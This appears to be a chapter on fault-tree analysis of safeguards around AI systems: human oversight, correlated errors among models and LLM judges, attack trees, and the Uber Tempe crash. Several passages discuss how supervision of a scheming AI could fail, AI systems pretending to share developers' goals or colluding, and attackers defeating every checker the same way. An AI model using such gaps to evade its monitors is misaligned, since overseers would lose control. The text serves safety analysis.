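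Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. Its duties were to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. A law amending the AI Act, which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

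### How much credit oversight deserves

The structure of the tree offers a good argument for relying on human oversight. A physician can know things that the model does not. She can examine the patient, order another test or notice that the scan belongs to somebody else. No device can replace all of that, and a pressure sensor cannot detect errors that are matters of judgment, such as an unfair decision. Gaube and colleagues report that people in many fields see oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They partly share that hope, but stress that oversight can fail easily and that researchers do not yet understand well what makes it effective.

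Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, complain in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that proposals for managing AI risk rely too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier. These proposals tend to assume, without checking, that oversight is possible. Equinor does count on people in its own plants, but it defines their role more strictly. Its "operational barrier elements" are specific safety-critical tasks that an operator or team performs at a particular installation. General supervision of a system would not qualify, but closing a particular valve within two minutes of an alarm might, and an engineer could test whether operators manage it.

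In 2025 Google DeepMind published a *safety case* for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most advanced AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that Gemini was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument relies on human oversight. According to the company, ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar supervision would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. The company's tests indicated that Gemini lacked that stealth.

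For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument. They found that it does not specify what the supervision consists of in practice, and that the comparison with employees is an intuition without much evidence. An AI system can work faster than an employee and on a larger scale, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. It can also produce more output than people can realistically review. Their objections cover most of the branches in the tree for failed oversight. Some cases never reach a reviewer because there is too much output, while automation bias and alert fatigue affect the cases that do. A fast system may also have done the damage before anybody intervenes.

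The reviewers give two examples of severe harm in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the errors passed through ordinary controls and took effect too quickly for people to contain them. These examples show that supervised humans can cause severe harm, but two incidents cannot show how often supervision fails.

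The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which is a good way to find gaps but does not give a balanced estimate of risk. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had meant the safety case as research or used it to decide whether to release the model. They also note that the company had identified some of the same doubts about oversight, and they regard the gaps as typical of the field.

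On the evidence so far, the critics are right that oversight should not get credit by default. To meet the process industry's tenfold minimum, for example, a reviewer would have to stop nine errors in ten. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment reduced errors by a factor of

1 / 0.545 ≈ 1.8

and the inexperienced ones by a factor of 1.25. That doesn't make review useless, because halving the number of wrong treatments is worth a great deal to the patients concerned. It does mean that Mercolli and colleagues' compensation argument depends on a level of review that a hospital has to demonstrate. Until it has, an analyst should keep the model's own failure probability low enough that the tree does not depend on the physicians catching nearly everything.

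### What helps reviewers find errors

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarizes research showing that this reduces over-reliance. However, some participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* switched to a wrong answer even after giving their own. A hospital can also record the physician's first reading and send every disagreement with the model to a second specialist, so that she can't abandon a correct reading just because the model disagrees. But she still has to read every scan in full, so the model saves her little work, and saving work may have been the reason the hospital bought it.

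Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a model highlights a fracture on a scan, a physician can check it by looking at that piece of bone. If the model reports that a scan contains no tumour, she still has to look at the whole scan to check, even with an explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to a model when its answers are harder to verify.

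Effective oversight also depends on the organization around the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on law and technology, recommends that overseers know they are allowed to override the system and that doing so will not harm their careers. A manager who rates radiologists by scans finished per hour in effect penalizes them for disagreeing with the model, since disagreement takes time. Overseers should also see the model's confidence and limits when they make a decision. Their training should include cases in which the model is known to be wrong. The mammography experiment suggests why this could help. Its radiologists had received roughly the opposite training, since they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

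Reviewers also need a manageable number of alarms. When nearly all alarms are false, reviewers learn that dismissing one is almost always correct. Sending them fewer, better-chosen cases makes errors easier to notice (U), but more errors then never reach them (N). A designer who lowers one of these probabilities should check whether the other has risen.

Known errors are useful for measurement as well as training. A hospital can mix scans with deliberately wrong model outputs into the ordinary workload and count how many the physicians correct. If they catch all of the first 30, the 95 percent upper bound on their miss rate is about 3 / 30, or 10 percent, which is just enough to support a tenfold reduction in uncorrected errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody must remove them before they affect a patient's treatment. Physicians who know about the test will probably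 look harder. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep planting errors, because the measured miss rate would be too low if it stopped.

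## Why several safeguards can fail together

Suppose that the railway fits a second camera model to its doors. Each model misses one person in 10,000, and the door stays open if either model reports somebody. Both models therefore have to miss a passenger before the door closes on her. Multiplying the two rates gives

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

This is correct only if the second model is no more likely than usual to miss a person whom the first has missed. If it misses half of those people, the true figure is

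1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 20,000

The second model then only halves the risk, and the multiplication was wrong by a factor of 5,000.

For a wrong prediction W and two safeguards that fail in the events S1 and S2, the exact rule is

P(W and S1 and S2) = P(W) × P(S1 given W) × P(S2 given W and S1)

P(S1 given W) is safeguard 1's probability of failure on demand, which here means the probability that it misses an error. P(S2 given W and S1) is the share of the errors missed by safeguard 1 that safeguard 2 also misses. Engineers can replace this share with safeguard 2's average failure rate only if the two safeguards fail independently.

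### Hard cases

Two models can fail together without having any connection, simply because some cases are hard for both. Let one occupied doorway in 100 be dark. Each model misses one person in 100 in the dark and nobody in good light, so its average miss rate is one in 10,000, as before. Even if the misses within dark doorways are independent, both models miss

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

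which is a hundred times the figure from multiplying the averages. In general, if q1 and q2 are the two models' chances of a miss in a given situation, then

P(both miss) = average of q1 × average of q2 + covariance of q1 and q2

The covariance is positive if the same situations are hard for both models, and negative if one model does well where the other does badly. When it is negative, two safeguards fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, an ordinary camera that fails only in the dark and a heat-sensing camera that fails only in strong sunlight would never both miss a person at the same time.

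### Drawing a common cause

A *common cause* is one event or condition that makes several components fail together. In a fault tree, it is a basic event that appears under more than one safeguard. Say that the door has two pressure sensors on the same cable:

```
Neither sensor stops the door
└── AND
    ├── Sensor 1 does not respond
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Sensor 1 breaks (B1)
    │       └── The shared cable breaks (K)
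    └── Sensor 2 does not respond
        └── OR
            ├── Sensor 2 breaks (B2)
            └── The shared cable breaks (K)
```

Multiplied out and simplified, like the formula for the phone that runs off the car's battery, this is

(B1 + K) · (B2 + K) = K + B1 · B2

One minimal cut set consists of a person in the doorway (P), a wrong prediction (W) and two broken sensors. Because the sensors share a cable, a single cable fault (K) can replace both sensor faults, which gives a shorter cut set, {P, W, K}. If the sensors had separate cables, every cut set would include two faults from the sensors.

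A common cause can also affect the model itself. If one computer runs both the camera's program and the sensors' software, and it can freeze while still sending the "clear" signal, that fault (F) defeats the model and all the sensors at once. The cut set is then {P, F}, which contains only one fault no matter how many sensors the door has.

### The beta factor

Analysts can't list every common cause. To allow for the ones they have missed, they often use the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

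P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers the shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1,

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

so the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, not once in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the shared failures.

| β | Both sensors fail once in |
|---|---|
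| 0 | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A third sensor would barely reduce the risk. In the simplest version of the model, a common cause disables all the copies, so a third sensor shrinks only the squared term, which was already less than 1 percent of the total. Halving β would roughly halve the risk, because nearly all of it comes from common causes.

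Engineers can estimate β for hardware such as valves and pumps from records of joint failures. They have no comparable records for newly trained models, but several experiments have measured how often programs and models fail together.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers often install several copies of a critical part, since parts that wear out tend to do so at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this benefit does not automatically extend to software, where failures come from design mistakes. Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate people write several versions from one specification. The system then compares the versions' answers and usually takes the majority answer. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control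 signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and reported the results in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted.

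Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The results for individual pairs are even more striking. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. Under independence, the expected number of shared failures is

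323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3

The actual number was 323. The Irvine program failed on every input that the Virginia program failed on, so it would have been useless as a safeguard for the Virginia program, despite being right 99.9 percent of the time. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as the Virginia program. So large a difference could not be predicted from the two Irvine programs' average failure rates, which were 936 and 260 in a million.

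The students made similar mistakes without copying each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero degrees and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that ordinary testing catches unusual mistakes but misses common ones.

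The experiment used short programs that students wrote to solve one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

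Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The systems used 23 models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many contained the same geometry mistake. The task called for the smallest circle enclosing three points, but these programs used the circle passing through all three, which can be far larger.

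Writing programs in different languages did not prevent them from failing together. Of 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures. On average, single programs failed on 387 inputs and groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs could easily outvote it. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

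*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found a smaller benefit. It tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent. This was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model.

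### Models that check other models

Developers also use language models to check the answers of other language models. One common check compares two models' answers and raises an alarm if they differ. It fails only if the second model makes the same mistake as the first, so its miss rate is

P(second model errs, given that the first errs) × P(same wrong answer, given that both err)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the last factor for more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another set, mostly with ten possible answers, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

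The 60 percent applies only when both models err. If the second model errs in half of the cases where the first does (an invented figure), comparing their answers misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the first model's errors. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as one would expect. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

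#### Nine judges, two votes

Instead of comparing answers, a developer can ask a panel of models to vote on whether an answer is good. Models in this role are called judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry about as much information as all k real ones:

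k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, no panel can reach the equivalent of more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent judges, whatever its size.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, although nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

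#### Better judges with more similar errors

Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three advanced models from different companies, as judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The models averaged 92 percent accuracy, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Smaller, openly available models were right 66 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

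A fault tree needs a conditional probability instead of a correlation. For two judges with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the conversion is

P(second errs, given that the first errs) = ρ + (1 − ρ) × p

which has the same form as the THERP formula for two human reviewers. For the advanced judges, this gives

0.56 + 0.44 × 0.08 ≈ 0.60

A judge that is wrong on 8 percent of all pairs is wrong on about 60 percent of the pairs that another advanced judge gets wrong. An analyst who entered 0.08 in the tree would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than seven.

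The 60 percent is uncertain because judges this accurate make only about 30 errors each in the 400 pairs tested. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, since all the judges that gave the right answer would be marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference to the correlation among the smaller models, but those models are wrong on a third of the pairs. If a judge is wrong on only 8 percent, a few bad labels could explain a good part of the overlap. Bad labels are less likely to explain the correlation of 0.60 on a second set of questions, where the advanced judges were right only 71 percent of the time.

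### Seven techniques with shared weaknesses

Developers also combine several ways of training or modifying an AI system so that it does not cause harm, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always coincide, the same as for a single technique.

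Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The system learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in general.
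- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each technique, according to Dung and Mai.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the system's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI system rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
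| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker system supervises a stronger one | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker systems | 2 | 0 |

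Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to apply to today's models, and they share five of the seven conditions. A developer who used all three would have five possible common causes that could defeat everything. Dung and Mai find debate combined with representation engineering more promising. Only two conditions could defeat representation engineering: early pretending (D) and good behaviour that does not carry over (G). Debate is also vulnerable to G but not to D. If X stands for any of the other conditions that could defeat debate, both techniques can fail together when

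(D + G) · (X + G) = G + D · X

One common cause remains, and every other combination needs two conditions.

An analyst can use this comparison to decide which common causes to look for, but not to estimate how likely they are. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so two techniques with the same weakness need not fail on the same occasion. The ratings are their own judgments, not experimental results, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Their text and table disagree in a few places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but rate it safe from both in the table. The paper does not cover monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, which may share fewer weaknesses with the training techniques.

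### What an attacker changes

The failures described so far happen by chance, but an attacker can choose which failures to cause. A combination of faults might occur by accident only once in a million years, but that low probability offers no protection if an attacker can easily cause it. The attacker can also wait until somebody is exposed, so the exposure condition no longer reduces the risk.

Security engineers therefore draw *attack trees*. An attack tree has the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree, but the attacker's goal is at the top, and each basic event can have a cost instead of a probability. The attacker has to pay for every input of an AND gate, so the costs add up. At an OR gate, the attacker takes the cheapest input. Here is an example with invented costs:

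```
The attacker gets past the safeguards ($5,000)
└── OR
    ├── AND ($90,000)
    │   ├── Defeat checker 1 ($50,000)
    │   └── Defeat checker 2 ($40,000)
    └── Misuse the maintenance switch ($5,000)
```

Suppose that both checkers fail together by accident once in 1,000 demands, while somebody leaves the maintenance switch in the wrong position once in 100,000. To prevent accidents, an engineer should improve the checkers, because they are more likely to fail. For attacks, the cheapest cut set matters more than the most probable one, so the engineer should secure the switch. A third checker would make it more expensive to defeat the checkers, but an attacker could still use the switch for $5,000.

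Common causes appear in attack trees as shared costs. If the method that defeats checker 1 also defeats checker 2, the attacker pays at most $50,000 for both instead of $90,000. Australia's Gradient Institute warns in *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems built from several AI models, that a single malicious input can make all the models fail at once, and that anyone watching would see them agree.

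Even independent checkers offer less protection against an attacker who can test attempts on them beforehand. Three checkers that each independently miss one error in 100 would all miss one random error in a million. But an attacker with private copies can keep trying until something gets past all three, and then use only that. Limiting access to the checkers can therefore protect more than adding another.

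The costs in an attack tree are usually rougher estimates than the probabilities in a fault tree. They depend on the attacker's skill and can drop suddenly if somebody publishes a tool for the attack. The tree also includes only the routes that its creators thought of.

### How to make failures less alike

Knight and Leveson doubted that developing software versions separately would be enough to give them different faults. They pointed out that hardware designers look for the causes of joint failures and change the design to remove them. A railway can do this for its doors by checking whether each thing that can make the camera fail would also make the safeguard fail.

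#### Different sensors

A pressure sensor works in the dark and responds to a wheelchair as well as to a hand, so the camera's main weaknesses don't affect it. The case for using different sensors rests mostly on physical reasoning like this, and it is strong where the physics is simple. A pressure sensor does add another device to buy, test and repair. A second camera of the same type would be cheaper, but bad light would affect both cameras.

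#### Different models and data

Two models that learned from the same pictures will probably have the same gaps. If the pictures include no wheelchair users, training a second model on them won't fill that gap. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. New data might reduce the overlap further, but somebody has to collect and label it.

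Buying models from different companies is easier, but it achieved little for the advanced judges. Their average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Google models. Mixing advanced models with smaller ones worked better, because the correlation between the two kinds was only 0.07. On these averages, a small model that is wrong about a third of the time would miss roughly 43 percent of an advanced model's errors, while a second advanced model would miss about 48 percent. The much weaker model is therefore a slightly better safeguard, but it would also flag about 33 percent of the advanced model's correct decisions as wrong, compared with 6 percent for another advanced model.

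Average correlation is an imperfect guide to choosing a partner for a checker. Hossain and colleagues show that if a few judges share a weakness, majority decisions can get worse even as the average correlation falls. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes the opposite point, that an average can hide a checker's value in a small, identifiable set of cases. Both are reasons to examine the actual errors before choosing.

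#### Checks that involve no learning

The Gradient Institute recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks. This is sensible advice, although the explainer doesn't test it. A rule such as "never exceed 40 on this curve" does not depend on training data, so a gap in the data can't cause it to fail. But many tasks, such as recognizing a person, have no simple rule. Safeguards that don't use machine learning can also fail together, as some of the 27 hand-written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. If the engineers who trained the model also write the rule, and they mistakenly believe that the curve is safe at 60, both safeguards will allow 60.

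#### Separate power, staff and test dates

Giving each pressure sensor its own cable removes {P, W, K} from the list of cut sets, but adds the cost of a cable. Separate power supplies likewise remove cut sets in which one power failure disables both sensors. If one technician installs both sensors and misunderstands the instructions, both may be fitted wrongly. Using a different technician for each sensor helps protect against this, but it costs more, and the second technician may still make the same mistake if the instructions are unclear.

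One improvement costs almost nothing. Suppose that each sensor breaks 0.1 times a year, independently of the other, and that a yearly test reveals the fault. Each sensor is then dead about 5 percent of the time, which suggests that both are dead for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. But if a technician tests both on the same day, both are most likely to be dead just before the next test. The true figure is

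(0.1)² / 3 ≈ 0.33 percent

Testing the two sensors six months apart lowers the probability that they fail together to 0.21 percent. The covariance is then negative, so this probability is lower than the product of their separate failure probabilities, because one sensor has always been tested in the last six months.

#### Testing for joint failures

Independence is very hard to prove by testing a finished system. To show with 95 percent confidence that two camera models jointly miss no more than one person in 100 million, the railway would have to observe 300 million occupied doorways without a joint miss. At 1,000 occupied doorways a day, that would take about 820 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities that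 aircraft need. It also finds the other arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

Testing for dependence takes much less data. The railway's engineers can collect pictures of cases that model 1 has missed and give them to model 2. If model 2 catches all of the first 30, it probably misses no more than 10 percent of such cases. If it misses 15, it is hardly worth having.

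### One strong safeguard or several weak ones

Several weak safeguards look better on paper than they usually are. Take Dung and Mai's ten techniques, each failing one time in ten, and assume a β of 0.1, so that a tenth of each technique's failures are common to all ten. The chance that all ten fail is

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

instead of one in 10 billion. A single safeguard that fails one time in 100 does as well as all ten together. Under this model, adding copies can never reduce the risk below βp, so a designer who needs a lower figure has to reduce β or find a safeguard that is better than βp by itself.

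How the safeguards combine also matters. A majority vote produces fewer false alarms than a rule that lets any one checker stop the action, but it also lets weak checkers overrule a good one. On one of Kohli's three sets of questions, the best judge was right 84 percent of the time and the panel 78 percent. The best judge also did better on another set, by 91 to 89 percent, and the two were nearly equal on the third.

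A single strong safeguard is therefore better than several weak ones when the weak ones resemble each other, when the others could outvote the best of them, or when an attacker could defeat them all in the same way. It is also easier to analyze, since every extra part can break or interfere with another. But somebody can switch a single safeguard off, or its cable can break without anyone noticing. If the engineers have overestimated it, nothing else prevents the model's error from causing harm. Several safeguards are preferable when they work in different ways, like the camera and the pressure sensor, or when nobody can build a single one that is good enough.

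The engineers can compare the two designs without knowing β by testing each as a whole. If a design stops the harm in 300 realistic demands in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than about once in 100, however many safeguards it contains.

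## What accidents show about failed safeguards

A fault tree usually describes accidents that have not happened yet, but an investigator can also use one after an accident by marking every basic event that occurred. If the tree is right, the marked events include at least one minimal cut set. If they don't, the tree is missing a way the harm can occur.

Take the driverless train's door, with the formula

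H = P · (O + (W + C + L) · (M + X))

and say that it has trapped a passenger (P). The investigator finds that the model missed her (W) and that the pressure sensor had failed (M). Together these events are {P, W, M}, one of the door's seven minimal cut sets, so they are enough to explain the accident.

Suppose instead that the model had detected the passenger, but an operator had overridden the safety systems (O) and the pressure sensor had also failed. The sensor needs repair, but its failure didn't cause this accident, because {P, O} is the only cut set that occurred in full.

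### When an event counts as a cause

The simplest test of a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. This works for {P, W, M}, since nobody gets trapped if any of the three events is missing. But suppose the sensor had failed and its software had also crashed (X). By this test, neither fault caused the accident, because repairing only one would not have saved the passenger, even though repairing both would have.

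Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *actual causality* that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it when certain other circumstances are held fixed. The theory has three main versions (original, updated and modified). *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) works out what each implies for a fault tree.

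If the events that occurred are exactly those in one minimal cut set, each of them is a cause under all three versions. If other events occurred too, the original and updated versions still count an event as a cause if it belongs to a minimal cut set whose events all occurred. Both {P, W, M} and {P, W, X} occurred in full at the door with two sensor-side faults, so the broken sensor and the crashed software are both causes under those two versions.

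The modified version finds the smallest sets of events whose removal would have prevented the accident, which here are {P}, {W} and {M, X}. The two sensor-side faults, M and X, now form a single cause with two parts, so the railway can see that repairing only one of them would not have prevented the accident.

In a tree where no event or gate feeds into more than one branch, the original and updated versions count no other basic events as causes. The door's tree is of this kind, so the broken sensor is not a cause when the override was on. In other trees, the answer can depend on the drawing. Caltais and colleagues use the example of a "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht, where an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public can ring a virtual bell, or the lock's operator can spot the fish directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both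 the public and the operator fail to act:

electricity + public · operator

The same cut sets also result from a tree with an AND gate at the top and the electricity in both branches:

(electricity + public) · (electricity + operator)

Suppose the electricity failed and nobody rang the bell, but the operator was watching. In the first tree, the public's silence is not a cause, because the operator would have made up for it. In the second tree, the original version counts the silence as a cause, but the updated version doesn't. The updated version can still give different answers for other pairs of equivalent trees. Caltais and colleagues consider such differences a strength of the theory, since an intermediate event might occur for a reason the analyst has missed. Investigators can avoid the problem by working from the list of minimal cut sets, for which the two versions always give the same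 answer.

None of the three versions ranks the causes. If a car's emergency brake is switched off and its driver is looking at a phone, both can be causes of the same crash, and the theory does not determine who deserves more blame.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

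| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
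| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, but the system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

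The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

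The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put a second person in each car to record unusual events, but it then gave that job to the driver too so that it could run more cars.

The top event in the tree below is a collision at deadly speed. This way, braking still counts as a safeguard if it happens too late to avoid the pedestrian but early enough to save her life.

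```
The car hits the pedestrian at a deadly speed
└── AND
    ├── A pedestrian crosses in front of the car (P)
    ├── Uber's system predicts her path wrongly (W)
    ├── Uber's system does not brake hard (B)
    │       [ruled out by design in this situation]
    ├── Volvo's system does not brake (V)
    │       [REMOVED before the journey: switched off]
    ├── The driver does not act in time (D)
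    │       [failed during the journey]
    └── No second person warns the driver (N)
            [REMOVED before the journey: job abolished]
```

The tree has a single minimal cut set, and all of it occurred:

H = P · W · B · V · D · N

Anyone reading this formula would count four safeguards. But V and N were already true before the car set off, and Uber's design made B true whenever the system recognized the danger this late. Setting all three to 1, as for the interlocks missing from the Therac-25, gives

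H = P · W · D

so the driver's attention was the only safeguard left. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down at the centre console. If a pedestrian had appeared at a random moment, the chance that the driver was looking away would have been about one in three. That is far from the tenfold reduction in risk that the process industry expects of a safeguard. The figure describes only one trip, though, and one that ended in a crash.

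#### Would each safeguard have worked?

Putting a missing safeguard under the AND gate assumes that it would have prevented the death, and the evidence for this varies.

There is good evidence that Volvo's braking system would have helped. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the car would have been going when it started to brake. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, recreated the situation on a test track with the same model of car, the correct speed and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

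The evidence about the driver is also good. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The effect of hard braking by Uber's system is less certain. Volvo's system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. Immediate hard braking might therefore have saved the pedestrian, or at least made the impact less severe. However, Uber's system also limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up.

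Nobody tested whether a second person would have helped. That person's main job was to take notes on a laptop, so they might not have been looking at the road either. The NTSB still considered the second person a safeguard, partly because their presence would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. If so, D and N were not independent, because removing the second person made the driver more likely to stop watching.

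The safeguards also differed in how much they depended on the model's prediction. Uber's emergency braking could act only after Uber's software had determined that the pedestrian was in the way, so the wrong prediction that created the danger also delayed the braking. Volvo's braking had its own sensors and software, so switching it off removed the only automatic safeguard that did not depend on Uber's prediction.

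#### One probable cause and six events

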